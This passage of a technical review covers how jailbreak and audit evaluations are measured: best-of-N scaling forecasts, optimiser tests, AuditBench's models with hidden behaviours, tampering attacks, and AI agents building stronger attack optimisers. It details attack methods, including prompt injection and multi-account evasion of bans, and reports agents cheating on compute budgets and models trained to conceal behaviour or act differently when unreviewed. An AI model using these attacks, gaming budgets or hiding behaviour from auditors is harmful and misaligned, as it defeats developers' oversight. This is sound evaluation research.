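Feng and colleagues tested SABER on three attacks, two models and two judges, using 159 HarmBench requests, the same number as Hughes and colleagues. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 75.2%, SABER's forecast was 74.3% and the obvious method's was 63.4%. SABER's largest error was about six points. Its average error rose to 2.1 points with 80 requests and 2.9 with 40.

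In the experiments, the ranking of two attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had a lower success rate on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 92.6% for random text changes and 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The formula can also be solved for N, to estimate how many attempts a target success rate would take. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per goal to predict when three combinations of attack, model and judge would reach 95% success. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. These errors are larger in relative terms because the exponent a becomes 1/a when the formula is solved for N. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts if a = 0.5, but 10,000 times as many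 if a = 0.25. At one point Feng and colleagues say that a small a means success grows quickly, but under their formula it means success grows slowly.

### New inputs or more responses

In each attempt of best-of-N jailbreaking, the program randomly changes the request and the model samples a response. Both steps affect whether the attempt succeeds. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs again 100 times each, the inputs worked only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the original successes depended partly on luck in sampling the response. But at least 70% of the successes on Gemini 1.5 Pro had taken more than 100 attempts, which suggests that a typical version of those requests worked less than 1% of the time, much less often than the successful versions.

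*Escaping Alignment* models the two kinds of luck separately, using an idea from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. For a given goal and a given changed input, the elicitation probability is

p = exp(−α − η/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here α is a barrier that depends only on the goal, η is a barrier that depends on the particular change to the input, and T is the temperature. For each goal, η follows an exponential distribution, in which low barriers are common and high ones rare. Five numbers describe how α and the typical size of η vary across all goals. If an attacker tries N changed inputs and samples M responses to each, the expected success rate is

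S(N, M) = 1 − average over goals of [average over inputs of (1 − p)^M]^N.

The experiments varied the inputs by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the weights. In a check on one model, results from changing the text instead followed the same form. On Qwen2.5-3B, the five numbers reproduced the measured success rates for all combinations of up to 100 inputs and 100 responses with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each of the 400 goals separately takes 800 numbers and reduced the error to 3.4 points. The fit at one temperature also predicted success at four others, with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than if the whole barrier had depended on temperature.

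If every attempt takes the same effort, the attacker should use a new input each time. Suppose half of the changed inputs succeed with probability p = 0.2 per response and the other half have p = 0. Ten new inputs with one response each all fail with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Ten responses to one input all fail with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^10, or 55%, because half the time the attacker has picked an input that never works.

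Sampling extra responses to the same input becomes worthwhile when processing a new input takes compute. A model has to process an input before it can respond, but it can then sample several responses without processing the input again. If processing an input takes as much compute as sampling r responses, then N inputs with M responses each take as much compute as sampling N(r + M) responses. For a typical goal on Qwen2.5-3B, the best number of responses per input is about 1.3 when r = 0.1, 4.3 when r = 1 and 9.1 when r = 4.

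Reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one, so r is approximately the input length divided by the response length. A laboratory that tests a 400-token template with 100-token responses should therefore sample about nine responses per input, if the template behaves like the inputs in this experiment. An outsider limited only by the number of queries should sample only one response per input. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that padding a request with long, harmless text can raise success more than using the same compute for extra attempts.

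### Whether the exponent stays constant

The trap model implies that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across goals. This distribution has fewer nearly impossible goals than a Beta distribution, so the failure rate falls more and more steeply on logarithmic axes instead of following a true power law. On Qwen2.5-3B, the measured local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

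The difference in accuracy between the trap model and the Beta method of Feng and colleagues is small for short extrapolations and larger for long ones. In extrapolations from 100 changed inputs to 10,000 on two Qwen models, the trap model's predicted failure rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method's were wrong by factors of 1.7 and 2.0. These results used a lenient judge, and a hand check found that only 14% of the responses it flagged on the smaller model were harmful. The trap model was still more accurate with a stricter judge, and with labels that required both judges to agree.

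Results on other models are consistent with a rising exponent, which would make forecasts from a fixed power law too low. Hughes and colleagues found that their forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates, and nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve forecasts were also below the true rate. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a developer than forecasts that are too high, because they lead the developer to underestimate what a patient attacker can do. However, the direct evidence for the trap model comes only from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

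After many attempts, how much goals vary in difficulty can matter more than how hard the typical goal is. In the fitted trap models, one attempt on a typical goal gets a flagged response about 6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 5% on Gemma-2-9B, but difficulty varies far more across goals on Llama. By the fitted formula, 1,000 changed inputs would leave about 1.5% of goals without a flagged response on Llama and fewer than one in 10,000 on Gemma, a difference of several hundred times. The amount of noise was tuned separately for each model, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

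Any list of goals is finite, so after enough attempts the measured curve departs from the true one. Once nearly every goal has succeeded, the average failure rate depends on the single hardest goal, whose failure probability falls exponentially, and the curve suddenly steepens. *Escaping Alignment* found that this steepening came later on longer lists, which suggests that it reflects the size of the list and not a change in the model's behaviour. The fast rise in success on Llama 3 8B may have the same cause. At a failure rate of 2%, only about three of 159 goals remain, too few to show how the curve would continue on a longer list.

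### Where extrapolation fails

Some goals may have a success probability of exactly zero. For example, a model can't reveal a fact it never learned, and a filter outside the model may block every version of a request. Suppose 5% of goals are impossible and the rest follow the Beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 5. The failure rate at 100 attempts is then 25%, compared with 21% if all goals follow that distribution, and a test on 159 goals could easily miss this difference. At 10,000 attempts the failure rate is 7.1% instead of 2.2%, and it never falls below 5%.

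Failures alone can't show that a goal is impossible. In *Escaping Alignment*, 39 of the 400 goals tested on Qwen2.5-3B had no response flagged by both judges after 10,000 attempts each. Any one of these goals could still have a success rate p of up to about 0.03% per attempt.

Attempts may also be correlated. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attempts in Hughes and colleagues' data were not fully independent, because the program sent them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, but they expect this to have little effect. Correlation matters much more when one decision affects many attempts. If a filter detects a request's topic and blocks every misspelled version of it, a tester learns little more from 10,000 attempts than from one.

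Companies that run commercial models can limit how fast a customer sends requests, and can close accounts. The curves leave this out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the company closes the account with probability q. The chance of a success before the account closes is

p/(p + q − pq).

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this chance is about 9%, although at least one of 10,000 uninterrupted attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker with 24 such accounts would have about a 90% chance of success if the company didn't link them. For a monitored service, the number of accounts an attacker can open may therefore matter more than the exponent.

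Finally, the model may change between the measurement and the attack. Feng and colleagues warn that a and b apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and list of goals. The 2024 fit for GPT-4o gives a success rate of 33% at 20 attempts. In a study by He and colleagues, the rate for GPT-5 was 7% with the same number of calls, though with different goals and a different judge. That single measurement doesn't determine how fast success will grow. Starting from 7%, the lowest and highest exponents from 2024 would give 58% and 88% at 10,000 attempts, but nobody has shown that GPT-5 follows either curve.

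The attacker's method can also change while the model stays the same. Hughes and colleagues began each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Without random changes, this prefix succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. Combined with best-of-N jailbreaking, it succeeded on 74% after 274 attempts, while best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 attempts to reach that rate.

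## When a search fails, is the model robust or the search weak?

In 2023, the best automatic searches over text could rarely make a safety-trained chat model swear. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two leading optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, which could insert up to thirty tokens into a harmless conversation to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. On GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA reached 84%.

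Two explanations fit the low rates on Vicuna. Its training may have left almost no inputs that produce the phrases, or such inputs may exist and the optimisers can't find them. One result from the same experiment favours the second. On a version of LLaMA that could chat but had no safety training, ARCA succeeded in only 2% of cases when its tokens came before the user's question and 61% when they came after it. Safety training can't explain the 2%, so ARCA must have had difficulty with the task itself.

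### Tests with a known solution

A tester can check whether the model is robust or the search is weak by running the search on a problem known to have a solution. If the search fails there too, its failures on other problems are weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues took this idea from earlier work on evaluating attacks, and built their tests on GPT-2 because querying it a million times takes little compute.

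They started with a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack", and put many different token sequences in front of it. GPT-2 continues with "Obama" after nearly all of these sequences, but a few change its answer. For example, if the sequence ends with an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. They recorded the model's next token for every possible sequence, or for a million random ones if there were too many to try. The target was the token that came up least often, with a frequency fixed at one in a million.

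The optimiser then receives the same text, the same target and the same number of tokens (2 to 20) to fill in. It passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target, even if brute force found a different one. The targets can be harmless because the test measures the optimiser, not the model's safety.

ARCA passed an average of 11.1% of these tests across eight sets, and GBDA passed 3.1%. When Carlini and colleagues made the task easier by letting the optimisers fill in ten times as many tokens as brute force had used, ARCA passed 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Brute force passes every test only because the tests consist of cases it had already solved.

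These failures are worse than they look because each test has many solutions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences. If one in a million of them produces the target, even the shortest tests have about 2,500 solutions each.

The pass rate also indicates how much a failure on a real problem should change a tester's mind. Let π be the probability, before the search, that an input producing the behaviour exists, and let r be the share of known solutions that the search finds. After a failed search, the probability that such an input exists is

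π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)].

If the probability that a solution exists starts at 50%, a failed search by ARCA (r = 0.111) lowers it to 47%. A failed search by a method that finds 95% of known solutions would lower it to about 5%.

This calculation assumes that real solutions are as easy to find as the planted ones. The real ones may be much harder to find, since an input with a frequency of one in a billion almost certainly wouldn't have shown up in a brute-force sample of a million. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat their tests as a minimum requirement. An optimiser that fails them is weak, but one that passes may still not be strong enough for Vicuna.

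### What became of the conjecture

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser might make safety-trained models produce harmful output. Their evidence included the failed tests and an attack on models that accept images. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an image search avoids the jumps between tokens that make text searches hard. The image attack made all four models tested produce the toxic phrases every time, within 500 steps. The language model receives an image as a series of vectors in place of token embeddings, so the result showed that some vectors produce the phrases but left open whether any text does.

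Later the same year, Zou and colleagues settled the question with GCG, which elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. On the test with exact harmful strings, GCG elicited 88% and GBDA elicited none, so a tester using only GBDA would have wrongly reported that Vicuna was immune.

According to Zou and colleagues, the components of GCG had all existed in similar forms before, and the gain came from combining them carefully. The failures of earlier attacks gave no indication of how close a working one was. AI agents have since designed optimisers that improve on GCG, so a failed GCG search may also reflect a weak search rather than a robust model. Similarly, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences, although the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority of them.

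### What failed random sampling shows

Failed random sampling supports a firmer conclusion than a failed optimiser does, but a narrower one. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent tries all fail, (1 − p)^N, is at least 5% only if

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. A tester who sees no success in N tries can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. After 100 failures the bound is 3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%.

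Here p depends on what the tester sampled. If every try used the same wording, p is the elicitation probability of that wording at the temperature used. If every try drew a new input at random, for example a new misspelling of the request, p is the average elicitation probability over all the misspellings the program can generate. The bound does not apply to a request in another language or a role-play that the program would never write.

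Even within the sampled distribution, the bound allows many exceptions. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 such strings. If a million random suffixes all fail, the average success rate is probably below three in a million, but up to 4 × 10^84 suffixes could still work every time, and an attacker needs only one.

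The tests on GPT-2 show how this goes wrong. If one in a million random sequences produces the target, a tester who tries 10,000 will find none 99% of the time. The tester can then correctly conclude that fewer than three in 10,000 sequences produce the target, but not that none do.

The bound also depends on the tries being independent. A GCG run evaluates 256,000 suffixes, but each is a small variation on the one before, so a tester can't put N = 256,000 into the formula. Missed successes matter too. If the judge misses half of all real successes, the bound doubles to 6/N. A tester who records N failures on each of 100 goals should expect up to five of the 100 bounds to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the tester has to use 7.6/N.

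### Models with planted behaviours

In all of these tests, the searcher knows which output to look for. People who audit a model before release often don't, because they want to know whether it has any bad tendencies, including ones nobody has thought of. Researchers can test an audit the same way they test an optimiser, by planting a behaviour and checking whether the auditor finds it.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most responses, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

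Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it by training models on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe a fictional model behaving that way. They report that after this training, the document-trained models admitted the behaviour when asked on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. A second round of training then taught the models not to admit it. This used either supervised fine-tuning on conversations with the admissions edited out, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trained the models away from the original admissions.

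The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a judge model accepts any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the results.

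| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the chat format. In a second method, it writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of conversations it saw in training. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations.

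The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted and hid a behaviour affected audit success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time when the behaviour was planted with documents and hidden with supervised fine-tuning, but only 22.2% of the time when it was planted with conversations and hidden with KTO. The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

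If an audit never raised false alarms and there was an even chance beforehand that the model hid something, the earlier formula would lower that probability after a clean result to 12% at a detection rate of 86.6%, and to 44% at 22.2%. An auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know which group it resembles, and so can't tell whether a clean result is strong evidence that the model hides nothing or almost no evidence.

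Different tools also miss different behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with plain chat. But it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, compared with 60 with plain chat. A second audit with a different tool may therefore reveal more than a repeat of the first.

### When the tool finds the evidence and the auditor misses it

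Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and used a judge model to check whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test helped the agent little or not at all.

Part of the reason is that the agent didn't use the tools it was given. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In another version of the tool, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the tool returns all the responses together. On document-trained models, this version reliably exposed certain behaviours, but agents with the plain version found them in only about 15% of audits. Using generated prompts raised the overall success rate from about 35% to 58.0% with no additional access to the target model.

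Tools can also distract agents from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many test messages to the target model as agents with plain chat. In half of the audits with summaries, the agents used those messages to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. Honesty steering made target models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

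The agent sometimes saw evidence of the planted behaviour but misread it. One planted behaviour is a tone that becomes more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and guessed wrong. A failed audit can therefore mean that the behaviour never appeared or that the auditor misread it, and someone else can check which by reading the saved transcripts. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same tools.

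### What a planted test can get wrong

A test with a known solution is valid only if the solution exists. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this by running each of their 56 models through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened models from this Qwen set for how clearly they showed their behaviour, and used only seven.

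Training can also introduce unintended behaviour. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the model's response should have been. The resulting models sometimes finished their own response and then wrote the user's reply to it. An auditor could have noticed from this that a model was odd without learning anything about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

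The success rates may be too optimistic for natural behaviours. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations, but a tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter ones.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test by Anthropic staff that included benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Five models are too few to estimate error rates. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty, and a method that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would clear both about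 as often. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the test doesn't cover models that conceal their behaviour, as AuditBench's do.

### Giving the tester more access than the attacker

Che and colleagues test language models by changing their internal activations or weights, which gives a tester more power than an attacker who can only send text. A model that resists such a tester will probably also resist that attacker.

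Every text input is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best possible embedding attack is at least as strong as the best possible text attack. A real search may not find the best embeddings, but it has a better chance of success than a text search because it can follow the gradient in small steps. There is no such guarantee for fine-tuning, so researchers have to measure whether a few steps of training achieve more than the best text input.

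Che and colleagues used five kinds of text search and six kinds of tampering to attack 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. They then tested each version on multiple-choice biology questions. One version scored 26% before any attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best text attack raised its score only to 28%, so a tester using text attacks alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, compared with 70% for the original model before unlearning.

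The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a private text attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate rather than a strict upper limit. All 65 versions come from the same small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

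A success with extra access is harder to interpret than a failure, because the attack may have put the behaviour into the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an already accessible behaviour more likely from training that adds behaviours the model couldn't reach before.

Embedding attacks can add content that the model hasn't learned. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each text without changing the model's weights. Given the right vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly, including passages from stories published after the model's release. It could also reproduce 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model can't have learned the random sequences, so the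 information must have come from the vector. An embedding attack that makes a model write one particular harmful text may therefore show only that the attacker stored the text in the input.

Che and colleagues reduce this problem by optimising each attack to work on any question and testing it on questions that weren't used to optimise it. A vector or a set of weight changes that stores the answers to one set of questions won't help with others. The objection still applies to fine-tuning, since some of the training examples were biology papers that could have taught the model something. But for six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. So few examples could hardly teach that much biology from scratch, so they more likely restored access to knowledge the model still had.

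This reasoning works for knowledge but not for tendencies, which are much easier to teach. Kane and colleagues planted behaviours in Qwen3-8B that appear only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the responses. Ten attacks without that trigger elicited the behaviour no more often than from control models that didn't have it, so an evaluator relying on those attacks would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was absent. Fine-tuning all the weights on examples of the behaviour doesn't reveal which models already had it, because the control models learn it too.

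Kane and colleagues therefore trained only a small random share of the weights. When they trained 5%, the models with a planted behaviour picked it up more strongly than their controls did, for all five behaviours. They found a similar difference in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their test prompts never produced this behaviour, but a large search by other researchers had. After training 5% of the weights that full training would change, the model reached 64% of the fully trained score for false claims about running code. For lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found, the figure was 0%. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and its error rates are unknown.

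A control can also show whether training a fresh model to imitate the one being tested creates the behaviour it seems to reveal. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the responses of 14 AuditBench models to ordinary prompts. When asked directly, the originals described their hidden behaviour in about 22% of responses, and the copies in 65% at their peak. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no planted behaviour, to check whether the procedure was producing these admissions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy of this model gave a matching description in at most 1.5% of responses. For the other two, emotional bonding and self-promotion, it did so in 16.5%, so a few admissions of those behaviours would be weak evidence that the original model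 has them. The copies of the models that did have them reached 100% and 97%.

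## How much do stronger optimisers change the result?

Researchers can measure how much a weak search distorts a result by improving only the optimiser and keeping the target model and budget fixed. *Claudini*, first published in March 2026 and later updated, uses AI coding agents to improve the optimiser. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the code and results of 33 published attack methods, then writes a new search program rather than writing attack strings itself. It tests the program and uses the result to plan the next version. People step in only if the agent gets stuck or starts cheating.

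### Forcing random tokens

The main benchmark uses a task unrelated to harm, in which the optimiser looks for a 15-token input that makes the model write ten specific tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The input contains no other text, and each run may use 10^17 arithmetic operations. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss should reflect better searching. If the target were an agreeable sentence, a method could do well because its designer knew what makes models agreeable.

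The input is longer than the ten-token target, so an algorithm could still succeed by writing the target into the input with an instruction to repeat it. This shortcut also means that the task has a known solution. Of the agents tested, only GPT-5.5 found it.

The benchmark ranks optimisers rather than complete attacks. The researchers removed templates, judges and other parts designed for jailbreaking, which some methods depend on. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search ranked near the bottom, although it had succeeded on every request to Llama 2 when used with its template and a good starting suffix.

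### How much of the lead survives tuning

A new method often looks better than an old one partly because its inventors tuned it for weeks and ran the old one with default settings. To reduce this advantage, the researchers tuned 25 of the 33 earlier methods with Optuna, which uses past trials to choose promising settings. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The agent got 100 experiments in total, first on Qwen, then on Llama-2-7B, then on Gemma-7B.

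On the Qwen targets used for development, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41. The agent's sixth version beat that, and version 82 reached a loss about ten times lower. The next table gives the average loss per token on new random targets. I-GCG, a descendant of GCG, had the lowest average loss of the tuned methods.

| Model | GCG, default settings | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's version 82 |
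|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On Qwen, the agent's loss is much lower than tuned I-GCG's, at 0.27 compared with 2.24. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 76% and 11% for each target token. Across all five models, the agent's average loss is only about a quarter lower. Without Qwen, the averages are 2.25 for the agent and 2.58 for tuned I-GCG.

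Version 82's average loss is 2.58 lower than that of default GCG, 1.38 lower than that of the best earlier method at its default settings (3.23), and 0.66 lower than that of tuned I-GCG. About three quarters of the apparent improvement over GCG therefore disappears when version 82 is compared with the best earlier method after tuning.

The agent's methods did worst on Llama-2-7B, where even default GCG had a lower loss than version 82. Too few experiments on that model can't explain this, because the agent ran 44 of its 100 there. The large gain on Llama-3-8B is better evidence of a general improvement, since neither the agent nor Optuna had used that model. Losses vary widely between targets, with standard deviations of up to 2.2 in this table, so the smaller differences may not be real.

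The tuning was unequal in some respects. Optuna ran 2,500 trials to the agent's 100, but it could change only numerical settings and worked only on Qwen, while the agent could combine methods and worked on three models. Tuning the earlier methods on all three might have narrowed the gap further.

### From random tokens to a defended model

The researchers then tried the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model should treat as data, such as an email it has to summarise. Here the attacker tried to make the model answer "Hacked". The best algorithm from the random-token runs succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best of the tuned earlier methods succeeded on 41 (82%). That difference is too large to be explained by chance.

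Only the search algorithm was transferred to Meta-SecAlign. For every case, it ran a new search for a suffix on Meta-SecAlign itself, with access to the model's gradients and a budget of 10^18 operations. The researchers also fed the suffixes to the model as token numbers. The model's software may split a suffix into different tokens when it is sent as text, so an attacker who can only send text might succeed less than 100% of the time.

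The agents had a larger lead in the earlier comparison on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, where the algorithms from two agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the agents developed their algorithms on that model, while the researchers report no tuning of the published methods for it. A low loss on the training request didn't guarantee success on new ones, so a tester should compare optimisers on requests that weren't used in training.

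### Where the improvement came from

The agents invented little and made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, working separately on random tokens, arrived at the same combination of two published techniques, and their versions differed almost only in three numerical settings.

To test how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers gave them only GCG instead of the full library. On Qwen, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12 with GCG alone and 0.12 with the library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 and 1.06 respectively. The agents still had internet access without the library, and Opus used it to find and copy another published method, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG. A defence tested only by GPT-5.5 without the library could have looked much stronger than it was.

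Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. In one series of 189 versions on the safeguard model, the best loss on the training request without cheating was 1.19. The agent then tried many random starting points and wrote the one that happened to work best into its program, which lowered the loss to 0.60. Later versions started from the previous version's final suffix and lowered the loss to 0.03, but this result built on dozens of runs while only one was counted against the compute budget. The researchers marked these versions as cheating and excluded them from the main comparison. Fixing the compute budget would not have exposed the cheating unless someone also read the code.

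### How a better search changes the picture of a model

The result changes most when the first test used a weak or fixed attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined two defences against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search that adapted its prompts to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the increase.

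A stronger attack can change a commercial model's apparent robustness just as much without more calls. He et al. built an attack called ReCode from one rewrite of the request, random text changes and a programming-style template. With 20 calls per goal, it succeeded on 85% of goals for GPT-5, compared with 7% for best-of-N jailbreaking. As in *Claudini*, the components were mostly old and the gain came from combining them.

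A stronger search can also change how defences compare. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and on a version of Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing even after an agreeable opening, sampling 50 responses to the suffix. After five steps of optimisation, both defences looked strong, with attack success rates of 7% and 4%, too close to separate on 100 goals. After 250 steps, the rate was 11% for the Llama 3 model and 52% for the Llama 2 model.

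Even the second ranking depends on the optimiser. Geisler and colleagues' judge-guided version of GCG succeeded far more often than ordinary GCG on a model with circuit breakers. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that 12 defences, including circuit breakers, are not robust to strong attacks. It warns that its success rates can't be used to rank those defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks and chose the attack separately for each.

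### Whether the optimiser or the sampling did the work

Beyer and colleagues tested whether optimisation improves the prompt. They compared the prompts from each step of an attack with the first prompt, sampling 50 responses per prompt. Of the five attacks they studied, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran. The other attacks probably owed much of their success to a good starting template or to the number of responses sampled. GCG mainly reduced refusals and did not make the answers more harmful when the model did comply.

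Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough comparison at equal compute. A GCG step takes about as much arithmetic as sampling 92 responses.

| What the attacker does | Arithmetic, in responses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 50 responses to the plain request | 50 | 46% |
| Sample 1,000 responses to the plain request | 1,000 | 65% |
| 5 GCG steps, then 50 responses | about 510 | 46% |
| 5 GCG steps with a different loss, then 50 responses | about 510 | 64% |
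| 250 GCG steps, then 50 responses | about 23,000 | 79% |

Five steps of ordinary GCG did no better than 50 plain responses, which used a tenth of the compute. The alternative loss, which makes the first word of the response as unpredictable as possible, did about as well as 1,000 plain responses with half the compute. Ordinary GCG reached 79% after 250 steps, but it is unclear from these figures whether 23,000 plain responses would have done better.

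How well a method works depends on the model it attacks, so a comparison at equal budgets doesn't settle which method is best in general. In He and colleagues' comparison at 100 calls per goal, Rainbow Teaming, which uses a language model to write varied prompts, succeeded on 98% of goals for Llama-3.1-70B and on none for one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead runs each attack with the settings from its original paper and plots the success rate against the tokens used per query. Using the original settings is the right way to check whether a published result can be reproduced, but a researcher who claims that one optimiser is better than another needs to give both the same budget and the same opportunity for tuning.

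### Training against a sequence of easier models

The same problems arise when the optimiser is a trained investigator model. Reinforcement learning rewards the investigator for prompts that work, but a well-defended target model refuses almost every prompt at first, so the investigator can't learn which refused prompts came close to working.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, start with a weakened copy of the target model. They train a small change to its weights, ΔW, that stops it from refusing, then create versions between this copy and the original:

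W_k = W₀ + (k/K) ΔW,

where W₀ is the original model's weights and K = 5. Training starts at k = 5, where the model rarely refuses. Whenever the investigator's prompts reach an average judge score of 60 out of 100, k drops by one. The last stage uses the original model, and all the reported success rates come from that model.

They compared this curriculum with two baselines. Direct training uses only the original model. The other baseline, the propensity bound (PRBO), samples a response y from the weakened model and gives the prompt x the reward

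λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x),

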